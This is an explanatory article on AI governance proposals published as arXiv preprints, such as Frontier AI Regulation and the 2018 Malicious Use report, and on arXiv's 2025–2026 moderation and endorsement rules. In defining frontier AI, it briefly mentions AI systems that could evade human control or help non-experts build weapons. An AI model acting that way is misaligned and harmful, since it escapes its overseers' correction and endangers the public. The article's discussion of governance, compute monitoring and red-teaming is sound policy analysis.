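# AI regulation proposals published as technical preprints

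## What a technical-policy preprint is

A technical-policy preprint is a paper that argues for a policy, has the layout of a computer science paper, and goes online before or without peer review. Since 2018, large groups of authors, many of them employees of AI companies, have published proposals for governing artificial intelligence in this form. The papers argue for laws, reporting duties or safety tests, and usually appear on arXiv, a free online repository.

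*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), is a good example. It lists 24 authors under a title in capitals, with raised numbers linking them to 22 affiliations, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, the Brookings Institution, several universities and a law firm. Asterisks mark the authors who did most of the work. An abstract follows. arXiv's stamp on the PDF gives the subject class (computers and society), the date (7 November 2023) and the version number (4). The paper also has footnotes, diagrams, two appendices and 286 numbered references. Fourteen of those references support the first sentence of the introduction, a fairly uncontroversial claim that AI can do society a lot of good.

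The paper argues that governments should regulate the most capable AI models, possibly through licensing. It looks like a machine learning paper at first glance, but it contains no experiment. Three of its five figures plot data, all taken from other people's work, and the other two are diagrams.

The small print under the names is also unusual. The authors call their text a "white paper" and warn that being listed does not imply agreement with every claim, or endorsement by the person's employer. Contributions ranged from writing to taking part in a workshop on a draft. In its policy on AI writing tools, arXiv reminds authors that each of them takes full responsibility for everything in a paper they sign. Full responsibility can probably coexist with partial agreement, though the combination is odd, and some of the 24 experts listed may dislike parts of the proposal.

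### What an arXiv listing certifies

A preprint is a research paper that its authors make public before any journal or conference has accepted it. *Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen et al., 2025), an interview study with 15 academics, cites an estimate that about 77% of computer science preprints on arXiv are eventually published in a peer-reviewed venue. That figure covers the whole field, and the rate for policy papers may well be different.

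Peer review is assessment by outside experts whom a journal or conference chooses, and who can cause a paper to be changed or rejected. In computing, conference committees do most of it. That power matters more to the definition than the expertise does, because many experts read drafts without having it. Anderljung and colleagues thank 35 people for feedback on their paper, including Jeremy Howard and Irene Solaiman. Howard and Solaiman were also the discussants at a webinar on the paper held by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the research organisation where Anderljung worked. On its event page, *How Should Frontier AI Models be Regulated?*, GovAI describes the webinar as a frank discussion of the proposals' upsides and downsides. The paper therefore received outside criticism, some of it in public, but Anderljung and colleagues were free to ignore it, and the paper was already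 out by the time of the webinar.

A position paper argues for a view or a course of action and reports no new research results. *Frontier AI Regulation* fits this definition, regardless of how its authors describe it.

arXiv does not run peer review. It runs moderation, a check that a submission is on topic and of a scholarly kind, which does not test whether the claims are right. Its *Submission Guidelines* ask for "topical and refereeable scientific contributions". "Refereeable" means that a referee could assess the work; nobody need have done so. Authors have to register, and newcomers may have to find someone to endorse them. After that the paper goes to one of several hundred volunteers with advanced degrees in the subject, who, according to *Volunteer Moderators*, give submissions "quick checks". If a paper looks acceptable the moderator does nothing, and it goes up. With an average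 of 24,000 new submissions a month the checks could hardly be slow. Moderators can move a paper to another category, and they can turn it down if they find it unoriginal, insignificant or plagiarised. They do not send the authors comments.

An arXiv listing means only that a registered author submitted the text by a given date and that a specialist saw no reason to stop it. Nobody at arXiv checked whether the cited sources support the claims or whether the proposed law would work.

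Position papers do not clearly count as scholarly. *Policies for specific content types* lists opinion pieces, information about political causes and proposals for future research among the content arXiv typically refuses. Position papers were never an officially accepted type, but moderators could admit them at their own discretion, as the news site The Decoder reported. That changed for computer science when arXiv's notice *Attention Authors* (2025) made prior peer review a condition. A policy paper that arXiv posted in 2023 got in because a moderator judged it to be scholarship rather than opinion, or let it pass as such.

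### How it differs from an article, a think-tank report and a white paper

The same text can be several of these kinds of document at once. OpenAI lists the example paper among its own publications as *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), dated 6 July 2023. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that employed two of the authors, also has a page for it, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), with the same title and date. arXiv's *Submission Agreement* allows this, since authors grant a non-exclusive licence, keep their copyright and may still publish the work elsewhere. A reader therefore cannot tell from the typeface and references which kind of document they are reading. The forms differ in who controls them, roughly as follows.

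| Form | Who decides that it appears | Who pays | Who can stop it | What can happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article | An editor, on referees' advice | Employers and funders pay for the research; subscriptions or author fees pay for the journal | The editor, often because of the referees | The journal can print a correction or a retraction, and the article stays online |
| Think-tank report | The think tank | Its donors, who may include foundations, governments and companies | The think tank's management | The think tank can edit the file or take it down |
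| Company white paper | The company | The company | Its managers and lawyers | The company can edit the file or take it down |
| arXiv preprint | The authors | Employers and funders pay for the research; foundations, member institutions and donors pay for arXiv | A moderator, on grounds of topic or scholarly standard | The authors can add new versions, and the old ones stay public |

These are the usual arrangements, but practice varies, especially among think tanks, some of which arrange substantial review before they publish. The last row may also overstate the authors' freedom, since someone employed by a company may need permission to sign a paper about how governments should regulate that company. Readers usually cannot tell whether anyone asked for changes at that stage. The disclaimer in *Frontier AI Regulation* establishes that the employers did not endorse the text, but not whether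 they had to clear it for publication.

Authors can revise a preprint after posting it without asking a referee. *Frontier AI Regulation*, for example, reached its fourth version about four months after it first came out. According to *To replace an article*, every change to the text creates a new dated version, except for edits made before the next announcement, and readers can still open the earlier versions. A withdrawal also adds a new version, with a public reason attached, and the full text of the older versions remains available, according to *Withdrawing an article*. The biology server bioRxiv has much the same rule, and its *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) compares withdrawn preprints to retracted journal articles, which also stay online.

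The preprint is closer to the journal article than to the white paper in its permanence. A company can replace a PDF on its own website but not the copy on arXiv, so readers can still find an estimate or a recommendation that its employees signed in 2023 and hold them to it.

The preprint is weakest as a signal of quality. Readers can judge a journal article partly by the journal's reputation, and some venues also publish the referees' comments. Zhou and colleagues point out that preprints are harder to judge in this way. A hurried reader is left with the list of names and institutions at the top, which in the specimen is long and impressive but partly disclaimed in the small print.

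### Frontier AI, training compute and FLOP

Nearly all of these papers use the terms "foundation model" and "frontier AI." Developers train a foundation model on broad data and can then adapt it to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are familiar examples. *Frontier AI Regulation* spread the term "frontier AI" for highly capable foundation models whose capabilities could pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples of such capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control.

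Anderljung and colleagues chose the word "could" because they wanted rules that apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. In 2023, they judged that no deployed model yet seemed dangerous in their sense. They left out narrow systems, such as one built only to search for toxic molecules, because they thought more targeted rules suited those better. They also conceded that their definition was too imprecise to put into a regulation. Some of them preferred a definition covering any development that pushes the limit of what AI can do, whether or not it is expected to be dangerous.

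Training compute is easier to pin down. A model learns by adjusting a very large number of internal values against examples, and every adjustment costs arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication, say, of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. (FLOP counts a total. The similar-looking FLOPS, with a capital S, is a speed, operations per second, and the two are easy to mix up.)

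Anderljung and colleagues use 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, as an illustration in an appendix. A machine that performed a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to perform that many. By the estimates they relied on in 2023, that much computing would have cost around 100 million dollars or more.

Policy writers like to measure training compute because a developer has to plan it in advance. Nobody can say before training whether a model will be able to help with a weapon, but the developer knows fairly well how many operations the training will use. However, compute is only a proxy for danger. As algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a fixed amount of compute corresponds to a different level of danger from one year to the next.

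### What there is to find out

The technical form clearly adds evidence to some parts of a policy argument, but what it adds to others is less obvious. The claim that more compute has tended to produce more capable models is empirical, and the second appendix of *Frontier AI Regulation* supports it with charts and citations. It also addresses the criticism that sudden jumps in ability are an artefact of measurement. The choice between a licence and a voluntary certificate, however, depends on how regulators and firms behave, which scaling curves don't measure. Because arguments on both subjects appear in the same layout with the same bracketed numbers, a reader might easily trust one because of the evidence for the other. Experiments can test whether readers do this.

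arXiv's moderators ask whether a submission will interest professional researchers, but Anderljung and colleagues were also writing for policymakers. Their conclusion calls on both groups to move fast and suggests that the United States or the United Kingdom take the lead. A civil servant who opens the PDF may not know what an arXiv stamp means, or may know and not mind. Citations in submissions to regulators give some evidence of who reads these papers, though a citation doesn't prove that anyone read more than the abstract.

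Nobody refereed these preprints, which may matter even though position papers contain no proofs or experiments to check. Referees can also ask for the strongest objection, or notice that a source does not support the sentence it follows. But a much-discussed preprint may draw more criticism in a month than a journal article gets from its two or three referees. Governments have also acted on unrefereed models before, so there are earlier cases to compare with.

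The most useful cases on these points are the large coalition reports from 2018 onwards, two papers from 2023, and a 2026 paper with senior company scientists among its signatories. They bring together company employees, academics and think-tank staff, and their proposals are specific enough to look for in later policy. A number in one of the 2023 papers, for example, later appeared as a legal threshold. But these are also the famous cases, and they will tend to make the form look more influential than it usually is, because a policy preprint that nobody took up leaves nothing to trace.

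## Coalition reports from "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) to "Computing Power and the Governance of AI" (2024)

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018), the earliest of the large coalition reports, grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017 called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Miles Brundage, of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, chaired the workshop and led the writing of the report, which had 26 authors. They shared the lead on a report with 59 authors in 2020 and co-wrote "Computing Power and the Governance of AI" (2024), which had 19 authors. For each of the first two reports, the ideas came from a workshop, a small group wrote the draft, and a wider circle contributed passages and comments.

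### Malicious use, 2018

On the first day of the workshop in Oxford, participants heard talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then split into groups to discuss threats and possible defences. The next day a smaller group agreed that somebody should write a research agenda, and voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable. Brundage, Avin and others then drafted "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" and sent it to everyone who had attended and to some other experts. Sixteen of the 36 people on the attendance list became authors, along with ten people who weren't on it. The workshop ran under Chatham House rules, which let participants repeat what they heard but not say who said it, so readers can't tell which ideas came from company staff and which from academics.

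*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) examines how people might deliberately use AI to harm the security of others over the following five years or so. It does not cover accidents, mass unemployment or arms races between well-meaning developers.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" bases its central argument on some general properties of AI systems. A system can be efficient, meaning that it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable, meaning that more computing power or more copies will get more of the task done. Spear phishing, for example, in which a fraudster sends a message tailored to one victim, works better than a generic scam, but somebody has to research the victim and write something plausible, which limits the number of attacks. If software can do this work, the fraudster can target many people and still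 tailor each message. From this sort of reasoning, the paper concludes that familiar attacks are likely to become cheaper and more common, that some new ones are likely to become possible, and that the typical attack is likely to be more effective, better targeted and harder to trace.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" examined these changes in three domains, digital, physical and political security, and included short fictional scenarios for each. In the digital scenario, an administrator called Jackie sees an advert for a model train set that an AI system chose to match her online profile. She opens the brochure, which contains malware that steals her password. In the physical scenario, a cleaning robot enters a ministry among the ministry's own robots, cleans for a while, then recognises the finance minister and explodes. In the political scenario, a man writes angry posts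 about corruption and buys materials for a protest sign. A prediction system flags him, and a police officer comes to his office. The report presented the scenarios as illustrations of what was plausible and said that some might never happen.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" offers uneven evidence for its claims. A chart shows the best image-recognition systems improving from about 70% accuracy to 98% in half a decade, passing a human benchmark of 95%. Two of the co-authors, Hyrum Anderson and Bobby Filar of the security company Endgame, had worked on software that learned to alter malicious programs until antivirus tools missed them. But the authors knew of no publicly documented attack outside research that had used AI. The chart and the experiments support the premise that the tools were improving and that some attacks were feasible, but they have little bearing on which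 countermeasures would work. For that, the authors relied on analogy with other fields and on their own judgement.

Perhaps for that reason, the four main recommendations are mild. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, and should avoid measures that impede research unless the benefits are proportionate. Researchers should let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on. The field should borrow good practice from areas such as computer security, and more kinds of people should join the discussion. Most of the remaining proposals are framed as questions. The most contentious is whether researchers should assess the risks of certain results before publishing them, or share those results only with trusted groups. The authors added that nobody should use worries about misuse as an excuse for commercially motivated secrecy.

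In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, but held back the full version over concerns about misuse, releasing it in stages during the year. This closely resembled the risk assessment that Brundage and colleagues had suggested, and three of their co-authors had worked at OpenAI when the report came out. The report could plausibly have influenced OpenAI, but the overlap doesn't establish this, because OpenAI could also have taken the idea directly from computer security, where Brundage and colleagues had found it.

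"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) raised the question, in an appendix, of whether AI vendors should pay outsiders who find and report flaws, as software companies already did. Its successor, written two years later by a partly overlapping group, recommended that AI developers try it.

### Checkable claims, 2020

The second report began with a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. Of the 35 people on the attendance list, 14 became authors, so most of the eventual 59 authors joined some other way. Five corresponding authors ran the project. Specialists drafted the subsections on their own subjects, and the organisers then looked for new authors with expertise that the workshop had lacked. Partly because of outside reviewers' comments on particular portions, the group narrowed its subject from trust in AI development to claims that can be checked.

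*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) is unusually open about the weaknesses of this process. It reports that women made up fewer than a third of the workshop's participants, that the group lacked geographic, political and religious diversity, and that "the report as a whole was not formally peer reviewed".

Their starting point was that AI companies had published a great many ethical principles, which bind nobody and which outsiders can't easily check. People who board an aeroplane, they point out, rely on laws, institutions and technical safeguards rather than on the manufacturer's publicity. They wanted AI developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements on which evidence and argument can bear. Ten recommendations follow, in three groups:

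- **Institutional mechanisms** include audits by third parties, "red teams" that attack a system to find its flaws, payments to outsiders who report bias or safety problems, and the sharing of incidents between developers.
- **Software mechanisms** include records of how a system was built and used, research into how models reach their outputs, and training methods that protect personal data.
- **Hardware mechanisms** include secure chips, careful measurement of computing power, and public money for academics who need computing power to test companies' claims.

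The technical form is useful in some of these subsections, such as the one on secure enclaves, which are isolated parts of a computer that protect data and programs even when an intruder has got into the rest. The report cites a test in which training a small image model inside an enclave took 12.9 minutes for each pass through the data, against 12.3 minutes without it. Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.8%. These figures help a policymaker considering whether to require such protection judge how much it would slow training and reduce accuracy, though only on ordinary processors. Specialised AI chips, on which developers were increasingly training their models, mostly had no enclaves to test.

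The proposal on measuring compute is the one that matters most for the later papers. It works roughly as follows.

1. A lab chooses a single project and counts as much of the computing behind it as it can. That would presumably include preliminary runs as well as the final one.
2. The lab converts the count into a form that others can compare with their own. This is harder than it sounds. An operation on 8-bit numbers needs less hardware than one on 64-bit numbers, so a plain total can mislead. The project may also have used several types of chip, or started from a model that somebody else had already trained.
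3. The lab reports the result and says whether other organisations could adopt its method.
4. If the method catches on, an auditor can compare the computing that a lab reports with the computing it has available.

In the last step, an auditor uses the measurement to check what the lab has reported. If a lab has 1,000 chips for 100 days, and each can perform 10^14 operations a second, together they can perform at most about 8.6 × 10^23 operations. If the lab reports one project that used 3 × 10^23, the auditor can ask what the chips did for the rest of the time. Idle machines and minor experiments may account for the difference, or there may be a large project that the lab hasn't mentioned.

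The authors asked only that one or more labs try this. They weren't sure that a common standard was achievable or who should see the reports, and they declined to call for comprehensive reporting by everyone. None of the ten recommendations called for a binding law, although the authors wrote in their conclusion that regulation would be necessary to make developers produce evidence for important claims.

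### Chips as a means of control, 2024

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) covered compute briefly, in one of many bullet points, on when it might be feasible and appropriate to monitor inputs to AI such as hardware, talent, code and data. The 2020 report included a subsection on measuring compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) devoted more than 75 pages to the subject.

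"Computing Power and the Governance of AI" argues that chips will be easier for governments to control than the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and finished models are files, which people can copy and share at almost no cost, while chips are physical objects. The paper attributes three useful properties to chips and a fourth to the industry that makes them.

Chips are detectable, at least in bulk, because training a large model often takes thousands of them in a data centre that uses a lot of power. They are excludable because it is possible to keep a buyer from getting them, which is much harder to do with an algorithm already in circulation. They are quantifiable because people can count chips and the operations they perform. Their supply chain is also concentrated. A handful of firms dominate chip design, manufacture and the supply of the most advanced machines for printing circuits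 onto chips, so a government would have few companies to deal with.

The claim in Sastry and colleagues' summary that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified" deserves some scepticism. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues had described the lack of any standard method for measuring it as a problem for honest developers, and ten people signed both papers. The two positions are probably compatible, since a rough count, good to within a factor of about two, may be easy to produce even though a precise and comparable one is not. Whether a rough count is good enough depends on the policy. It would be enough to spot a very large training run, but a developer whose run came out just under a legal limit could dispute it.

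"Computing Power and the Governance of AI" then describes how a government might use these properties to see more of what developers are doing, influence who gets computing power, or enforce rules. It gives twelve illustrative mechanisms, four for each purpose. Some are fairly gentle, such as requiring cloud providers to report large training runs or keeping an international register of AI chips. Others would be drastic, such as physical limits on how many chips can be networked together, or a system under which several parties share control over a risky training run. The paper does not recommend any particular mechanism, and says that its authors differ considerably over which, if any, would be desirable.

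"Computing Power and the Governance of AI" also sets out many of the objections to its own proposal. Monitoring could expose personal data or commercial secrets, and control over chips could concentrate power. Any fixed limit would become less effective as algorithms and hardware improve. A small specialised model may be dangerous while using very little compute. Companies and countries would also have reasons to smuggle chips, evade the rules or build their own supply. In response, the paper suggests that governments leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, protect privacy, and use compute controls only where a risk justifies acting in advance. It also suggests reviewing the controls periodically and attaching procedural safeguards to them.

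Sastry and colleagues focus on deep learning, the branch of AI behind current language models, which uses far more computing power than some other techniques. They concede in a footnote that this focus biases their analysis towards the conclusion that compute is important, but consider it justified because deep learning dominates the field.

### What a long author list shows

The table gives the counts from the four title pages in sequence, including the 2023 paper used as an example earlier. No journal appears on any of them.

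| Report | Date | Authors | Affiliations | Authors with a company affiliation | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | February 2018 | 26 | About 15 | 5 (OpenAI 3, Endgame 2) | 100 pages |
| *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* | April 2020 | 59 | 30 | 18 (OpenAI 10, Google 5, and one each at Adelard, Intel and Remedy.AI) | Over 70 pages |
| *Frontier AI Regulation* | July 2023 | 24 | 22 | Several, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft | Two appendices and 286 references |
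| *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | February 2024 | 19 | 15 | 5 (all OpenAI) | Over 75 pages |

The 2018 count depends on whether an institute and its university count once or twice, and GovAI's page for *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* gives 14. Among the companies, Endgame sold security software and Adelard assesses the safety of other people's systems, so neither had the same stake in AI rules as OpenAI or Google.

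The author lists show some breadth of input. The 2018 report is better for including people who had tried to fool antivirus software, and no one person could have written every subsection of the 2020 report. However, the reports of 2018, 2020 and 2024 share many authors, with 104 author entries but only 84 different people. Ten of the 26 authors from 2018 signed again in 2020, and ten of the 19 from 2024 had signed in 2020. Brundage, Avin and their Cambridge colleague Haydn Belfield signed all three. Markus Anderljung, listed last in 2020, was the first author of *Frontier AI Regulation* in 2023. Treating similar conclusions in these papers as the views of independent groups would therefore count some opinions several times.

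Authorship also required a relatively small contribution. People could qualify for the 2020 report by writing, researching or reviewing a section, and some authors contributed content through the workshop or later discussions. Unlike a journal's referees, reviewers could be listed as authors. This gives useful critics some credit for their work, but as the list grows, fewer knowledgeable outsiders remain to assess the result.

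The coalition reports caution readers not to assume that their authors agree on everything. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) acknowledges that "many disagreements" remained between its authors. The 2020 report has a disclaimer that "inclusion as author does not imply endorsement of all aspects of the report", which applies to 54 contributors but not to the five primary authors. In "Computing Power and the Governance of AI" (2024), the disclaimer covers all 19 authors, including the eight primary ones, so strictly speaking a reader can't assume that any of them agrees with everything in the paper.

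A coalition report's authors contribute to the text but do not necessarily endorse all of it, unlike an open letter's signatories, who usually endorse a text they did not help write. An author's name on a report shows that the person took part and found nothing objectionable enough to make them withdraw. That is worth knowing about an OpenAI employee, for example, but it is weak evidence for any particular proposal. The order of names is also informative when the authors explain it. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" lists its authors in order of contribution, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic, is last of the 26.

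People close to the 2018 report have described it in ways that make the coalition look more formal than it was. Filar's page for the report lists OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for a New American Security among the workshop's conveners, but the report's appendix names three organisers, all of them research centres at Oxford or Cambridge. CSER's *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?* (2019) says that the centre's staff wrote the report "with 26 international experts", although 26 is the total number of authors, including four from CSER.

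Descriptions of the report's status also conflict. Filar calls the report by Brundage and colleagues an arXiv preprint, while CSER's page labels it a "Peer-reviewed paper". The report mentions comments from workshop participants and other experts, but no journal or referee who could reject it. CSER may have meant that informal review, or the label may just be a website category.

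## Why governance researchers post on arXiv, and its 2025 rule on position papers

Papers such as *Frontier AI Regulation* are also on the websites of their authors' institutions, so the authors presumably wanted something from arXiv that those sites don't offer.

### What researchers say about posting

Governance researchers have said little about why they post on arXiv. The closest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who interviewed 15 academics in AI and human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) for about an hour each. Seven were PhD students, and the participants' research experience ranged from two years to more than 30. Five participants put all their papers on preprint servers, and two had never posted one. Two participants work fairly close to AI governance: a PhD student who studies machine learning and law, and an assistant professor interested in how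 to govern AI and similar systems.

The table shows how many participants raised each reason. The last column is a judgement about policy papers, which Zhou and colleagues did not study separately.

| Reason to post | Participants, out of 15 | Does it apply to a policy paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility among a huge number of papers | 13 | Yes, if the authors want AI researchers to read it |
| The pace of the field, including the fear that a rival will publish first | 13 | Partly, since a government's timetable usually matters more than a rival's |
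| Poor or overly strict peer review | 11 | Yes, especially for work that falls between disciplines |
| Custom in the field | 9 | Yes for computer scientists, less so for lawyers |
| Slow peer review | 7 | Yes |
| Citations | 7 | Yes |
| Journal paywalls | 3 | Only as a reason to avoid journals, because think-tank reports are usually free |

The sample is small, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it leans towards PhD students and people with strong opinions about preprints. The counts are therefore a rough guide to which reasons matter to computing academics, and are even less reliable for people who write about regulation.

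The PhD student gave perhaps the best reason for governance researchers to use arXiv, which is that no other venue quite fits their work. When he submits work on AI and law, reviewers from each discipline often tell him to try the other one. He has also struggled to get conferences to accept non-technical pieces such as three-page policy briefs, so he uses arXiv and his own blog. Even arXiv isn't ideal for the briefs, since its *Policies for specific content types* lists "very short work" among the things it typically refuses. A long paper with hundreds of references has a better chance, which may be one reason policy preprints are so long.

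The assistant professor complained that one of her articles took almost two years to appear online after a journal had accepted it. Another participant's paper was rejected after two years in review, even though it had been only a minor revision away from acceptance. The assistant professor also pointed out that lawmakers, unlike universities, often have no journal subscriptions. This is a good argument against paywalled journals, but not for choosing arXiv over a think tank's website.

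arXiv does offer an audience. The PhD student no longer looks through conference proceedings but instead picks papers by their relevance to his work, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Another participant's most cited paper is a preprint from a workshop that published no proceedings. A commentator in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* suggested that in AI and computer science, a complete paper on arXiv can confer status. If so, a policy paper there can reach people who build AI systems and might never open a think tank's report, in a format they associate with research.

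Search engines give researchers another reason to post on arXiv. A professor who took part in the interviews complained that Google Scholar, which many academics use to find papers, favours arXiv versions over published ones, so readers don't see that her work has passed peer review. This bias helps authors whose papers have no published version. Researchers in AI alignment, the neighbouring field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have urged one another to turn their better forum posts into arXiv papers for much the same reason. Google Scholar then lists the work, citations accumulate, and outsiders who see the citations may take it more seriously. One of these researchers was paying about 200 dollars to have a post converted into LaTeX, the typesetting system used for most mathematics and computer science papers, so the technical appearance can evidently be added late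 and at little cost.

A dated, permanent copy also protects the credit for having an idea first. The PhD student recalled two very similar papers posted two days apart, and thought that either team would have lost its claim to novelty without a preprint. Policy authors probably worry less about this, because a second paper recommending the same law makes the first more persuasive, if anything.

Ten of the participants, however, worried about the lack of quality control on preprint servers, and five about the lack of formal recognition for preprints. One resented reviewers who told her to cite a preprint "that would have been rejected nine times out of 10". Think-tank and company staff don't have a tenure committee to satisfy, so the lack of recognition probably deters them less than it deters academics.

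### The rule of October 2025

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced that it would take review articles (surveys of existing research) and position papers in computer science only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them. Authors have to include proof. arXiv will probably reject papers without it, according to the announcement quoted by the news site 404 Media.

arXiv blamed volume. It was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and large language models had made papers without new results quick and easy to write. Many of the reviews were little more than annotated bibliographies. Such papers used to be rare and good, as The Decoder summarised arXiv's account. arXiv can't check quality in depth, so it decided to rely on journals and conferences to do so. It has nearly 30 staff, and in recent months it has often received more than 30,000 submissions.

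These reasons support the rule more strongly for review articles than for position papers. The monthly figure and the complaint about bibliographies both concern reviews, and neither 404 Media nor The Decoder reports a figure for position papers. A language model can produce an opinion as easily as a survey, so arXiv may well have been right to expect the same problem with position papers, though it offered much less evidence of it.

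arXiv also maintained that it was enforcing an old policy more strictly rather than making a new one. That is correct on paper, since moderators had only ever admitted position papers at their discretion. In practice the change is large. An author who wants to post a position paper in computer science must now wait until the paper is no longer a preprint in the usual sense. It was also easy to misread. 404 Media's first version of its story gave the impression that arXiv had stopped taking any computer science paper still under review, and the site later corrected it.

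### Does the rule exempt "Computers and Society"?

arXiv divides computer science into subject classes with short codes. Papers on artificial intelligence go under cs.AI, and papers on law, ethics and social effects often go under cs.CY, "Computers and Society". Authors choose a main class and can list the paper in others as well.

In *Attention Authors*, arXiv applies the rule to its computer science category, which includes cs.CY. Some accounts suggest that cs.CY is exempt, but this overstates what arXiv is reported to have said. According to The Decoder, regular research papers are unaffected, including those on the social impacts of technology. That exemption depends on the type of paper, not on where in computer science it is filed. A survey of how teachers use chatbots would count as research, while an essay urging governments to ban chatbots in schools would presumably count as a position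 paper, even if both were filed under cs.CY.

If the two best-known policy preprints of 2023 were submitted to arXiv today without acceptance by a journal or conference, whether they were posted would depend heavily on the moderator. Anderljung and colleagues submitted *Frontier AI Regulation* with cs.CY as its primary category, while *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, which proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, has cs.AI as its primary category.

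On a strict reading of the rule, *Frontier AI Regulation* is a position paper that arXiv should turn down, because it reports no new results and its main purpose is to recommend regulation. The outside comments its authors received would not help, since the rule calls for review by a journal or conference. The authors could ask the moderator to treat the paper as research on social impact because it is about technology and society, and they could point to its charts and references.

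*Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* could be defended differently, on the grounds that a scheme for testing models is a contribution to AI research even without new test results. A cs.AI moderator might accept this, because papers in the field often propose methods. Another might reply that the rule is meant for exactly this kind of proposal. Moving the paper to cs.CY wouldn't obviously improve its chances.

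If arXiv turned the papers down, the authors would have to find a venue and wait for acceptance, which one participant in Zhou and colleagues' interviews said usually takes a year or more. A year's delay would have put *Frontier AI Regulation* on arXiv after *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The text would still have been on the institutions' websites from the start, but it would have lacked arXiv's readers and public record of versions during the months when the paper was news.

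Authors could also avoid the rule by adding a small survey or experiment, then arguing that the new results make the paper a research article. This could improve the evidence in some policy papers, but in others the addition would probably have little bearing on the recommendation.

Policy papers still appear in cs.CY. "The LLM Mirage", by Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie, is the first of six new submissions in the class's daily listing for 12 January 2026 (*Computers and Society*, 2026). Its abstract opens with American policy on AI security, and its subtitle, which mentions "the subversion of weaponization controls", suggests that it argues a position. The moderator may have judged it to be research, or Gupta and Reddie may have supplied proof of acceptance. The listing shows that papers on the subject are still accepted, though one example isn't enough to tell how strictly arXiv applies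 the rule.

### Endorsement and suspensions in 2026

arXiv then made it harder to become an author. Anyone submitting to a section for the first time needs an endorsement, which used to be automatic for most people with an email address at a recognised university or research institution. Since 21 January 2026 such an address has no longer been enough. As Jones (2026) reported, newcomers need an established arXiv author in their own field to endorse them, while people who have already posted in that section do not. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told her that the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish, a large fraction of it written with AI.

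Mathematics has its own endorsement rule, described in arXiv's *Math Endorsement*. Automatic endorsement requires authors to have an institutional address and to have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted.

arXiv expects endorsers to know the person they endorse or look at the paper, and to check that the paper suits the subject area, but not to verify that it is correct. To qualify, an endorser must have written a certain number of papers in the area, submitted between three months and five years earlier.

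The new endorsement requirement should make little difference to the large coalitions. Only the submitter needs an endorsement, and a group of 24 authors will nearly always include someone who has posted in computer science before. Posting is harder for a lawyer or former civil servant writing alone, particularly one who knows no computer scientists. The requirement therefore favours policy proposals with at least one technical author, whether or not they need technical expertise.

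In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that arXiv would ban authors for a year if their paper contained clear proof that they hadn't checked text from a language model, 404 Media reported. His examples included references that don't exist and a chatbot's comments to its user. In CERN Courier (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described the threshold as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Policy preprints are at greater risk than most papers because their reference lists are so long. When members of a coalition draft different sections, someone also needs to check all the references, and the members can't assume that a disclaimer saying they only partly agree with the paper would protect them.

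### Objections, and where else authors can post

The case against requiring peer review before posting is strongest for urgent policy work. Zhou and colleagues, writing about conferences in general rather than arXiv's rule, warn that low acceptance rates may keep AI governance research from reaching regulators in time. Their participants also complained of slow and careless reviews. If reviewers judge papers poorly, a rule that relies on them will shut out some good ones. arXiv answers, in effect, that its volunteers cannot read everything and that their time should go to new research.

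Outsiders have also objected to the endorsement system. *Open Letter* (2026), by an independent researcher, argues that the requirement puts some groups at a structural disadvantage, and suggests that arXiv provisionally accept papers from unendorsed authors and review them itself. The researcher says that arXiv didn't engage with the argument and, after the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, replied that it could not make exceptions. This is only one side of a private exchange. The proposal itself would give arXiv's reviewers more of the work that the new rules are supposed to reduce.

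Philip Cohen, who directs the social science preprint server SocArXiv, has made a more general case for accepting weak papers. He argues that most readers arrive through a link to a particular paper, so the bad work on the server does little harm to the good. He adds that trying to detect AI-written papers would start an arms race that a small volunteer service would lose. arXiv's rule avoids that race because a moderator can check a letter of acceptance without deciding who or what wrote the paper.

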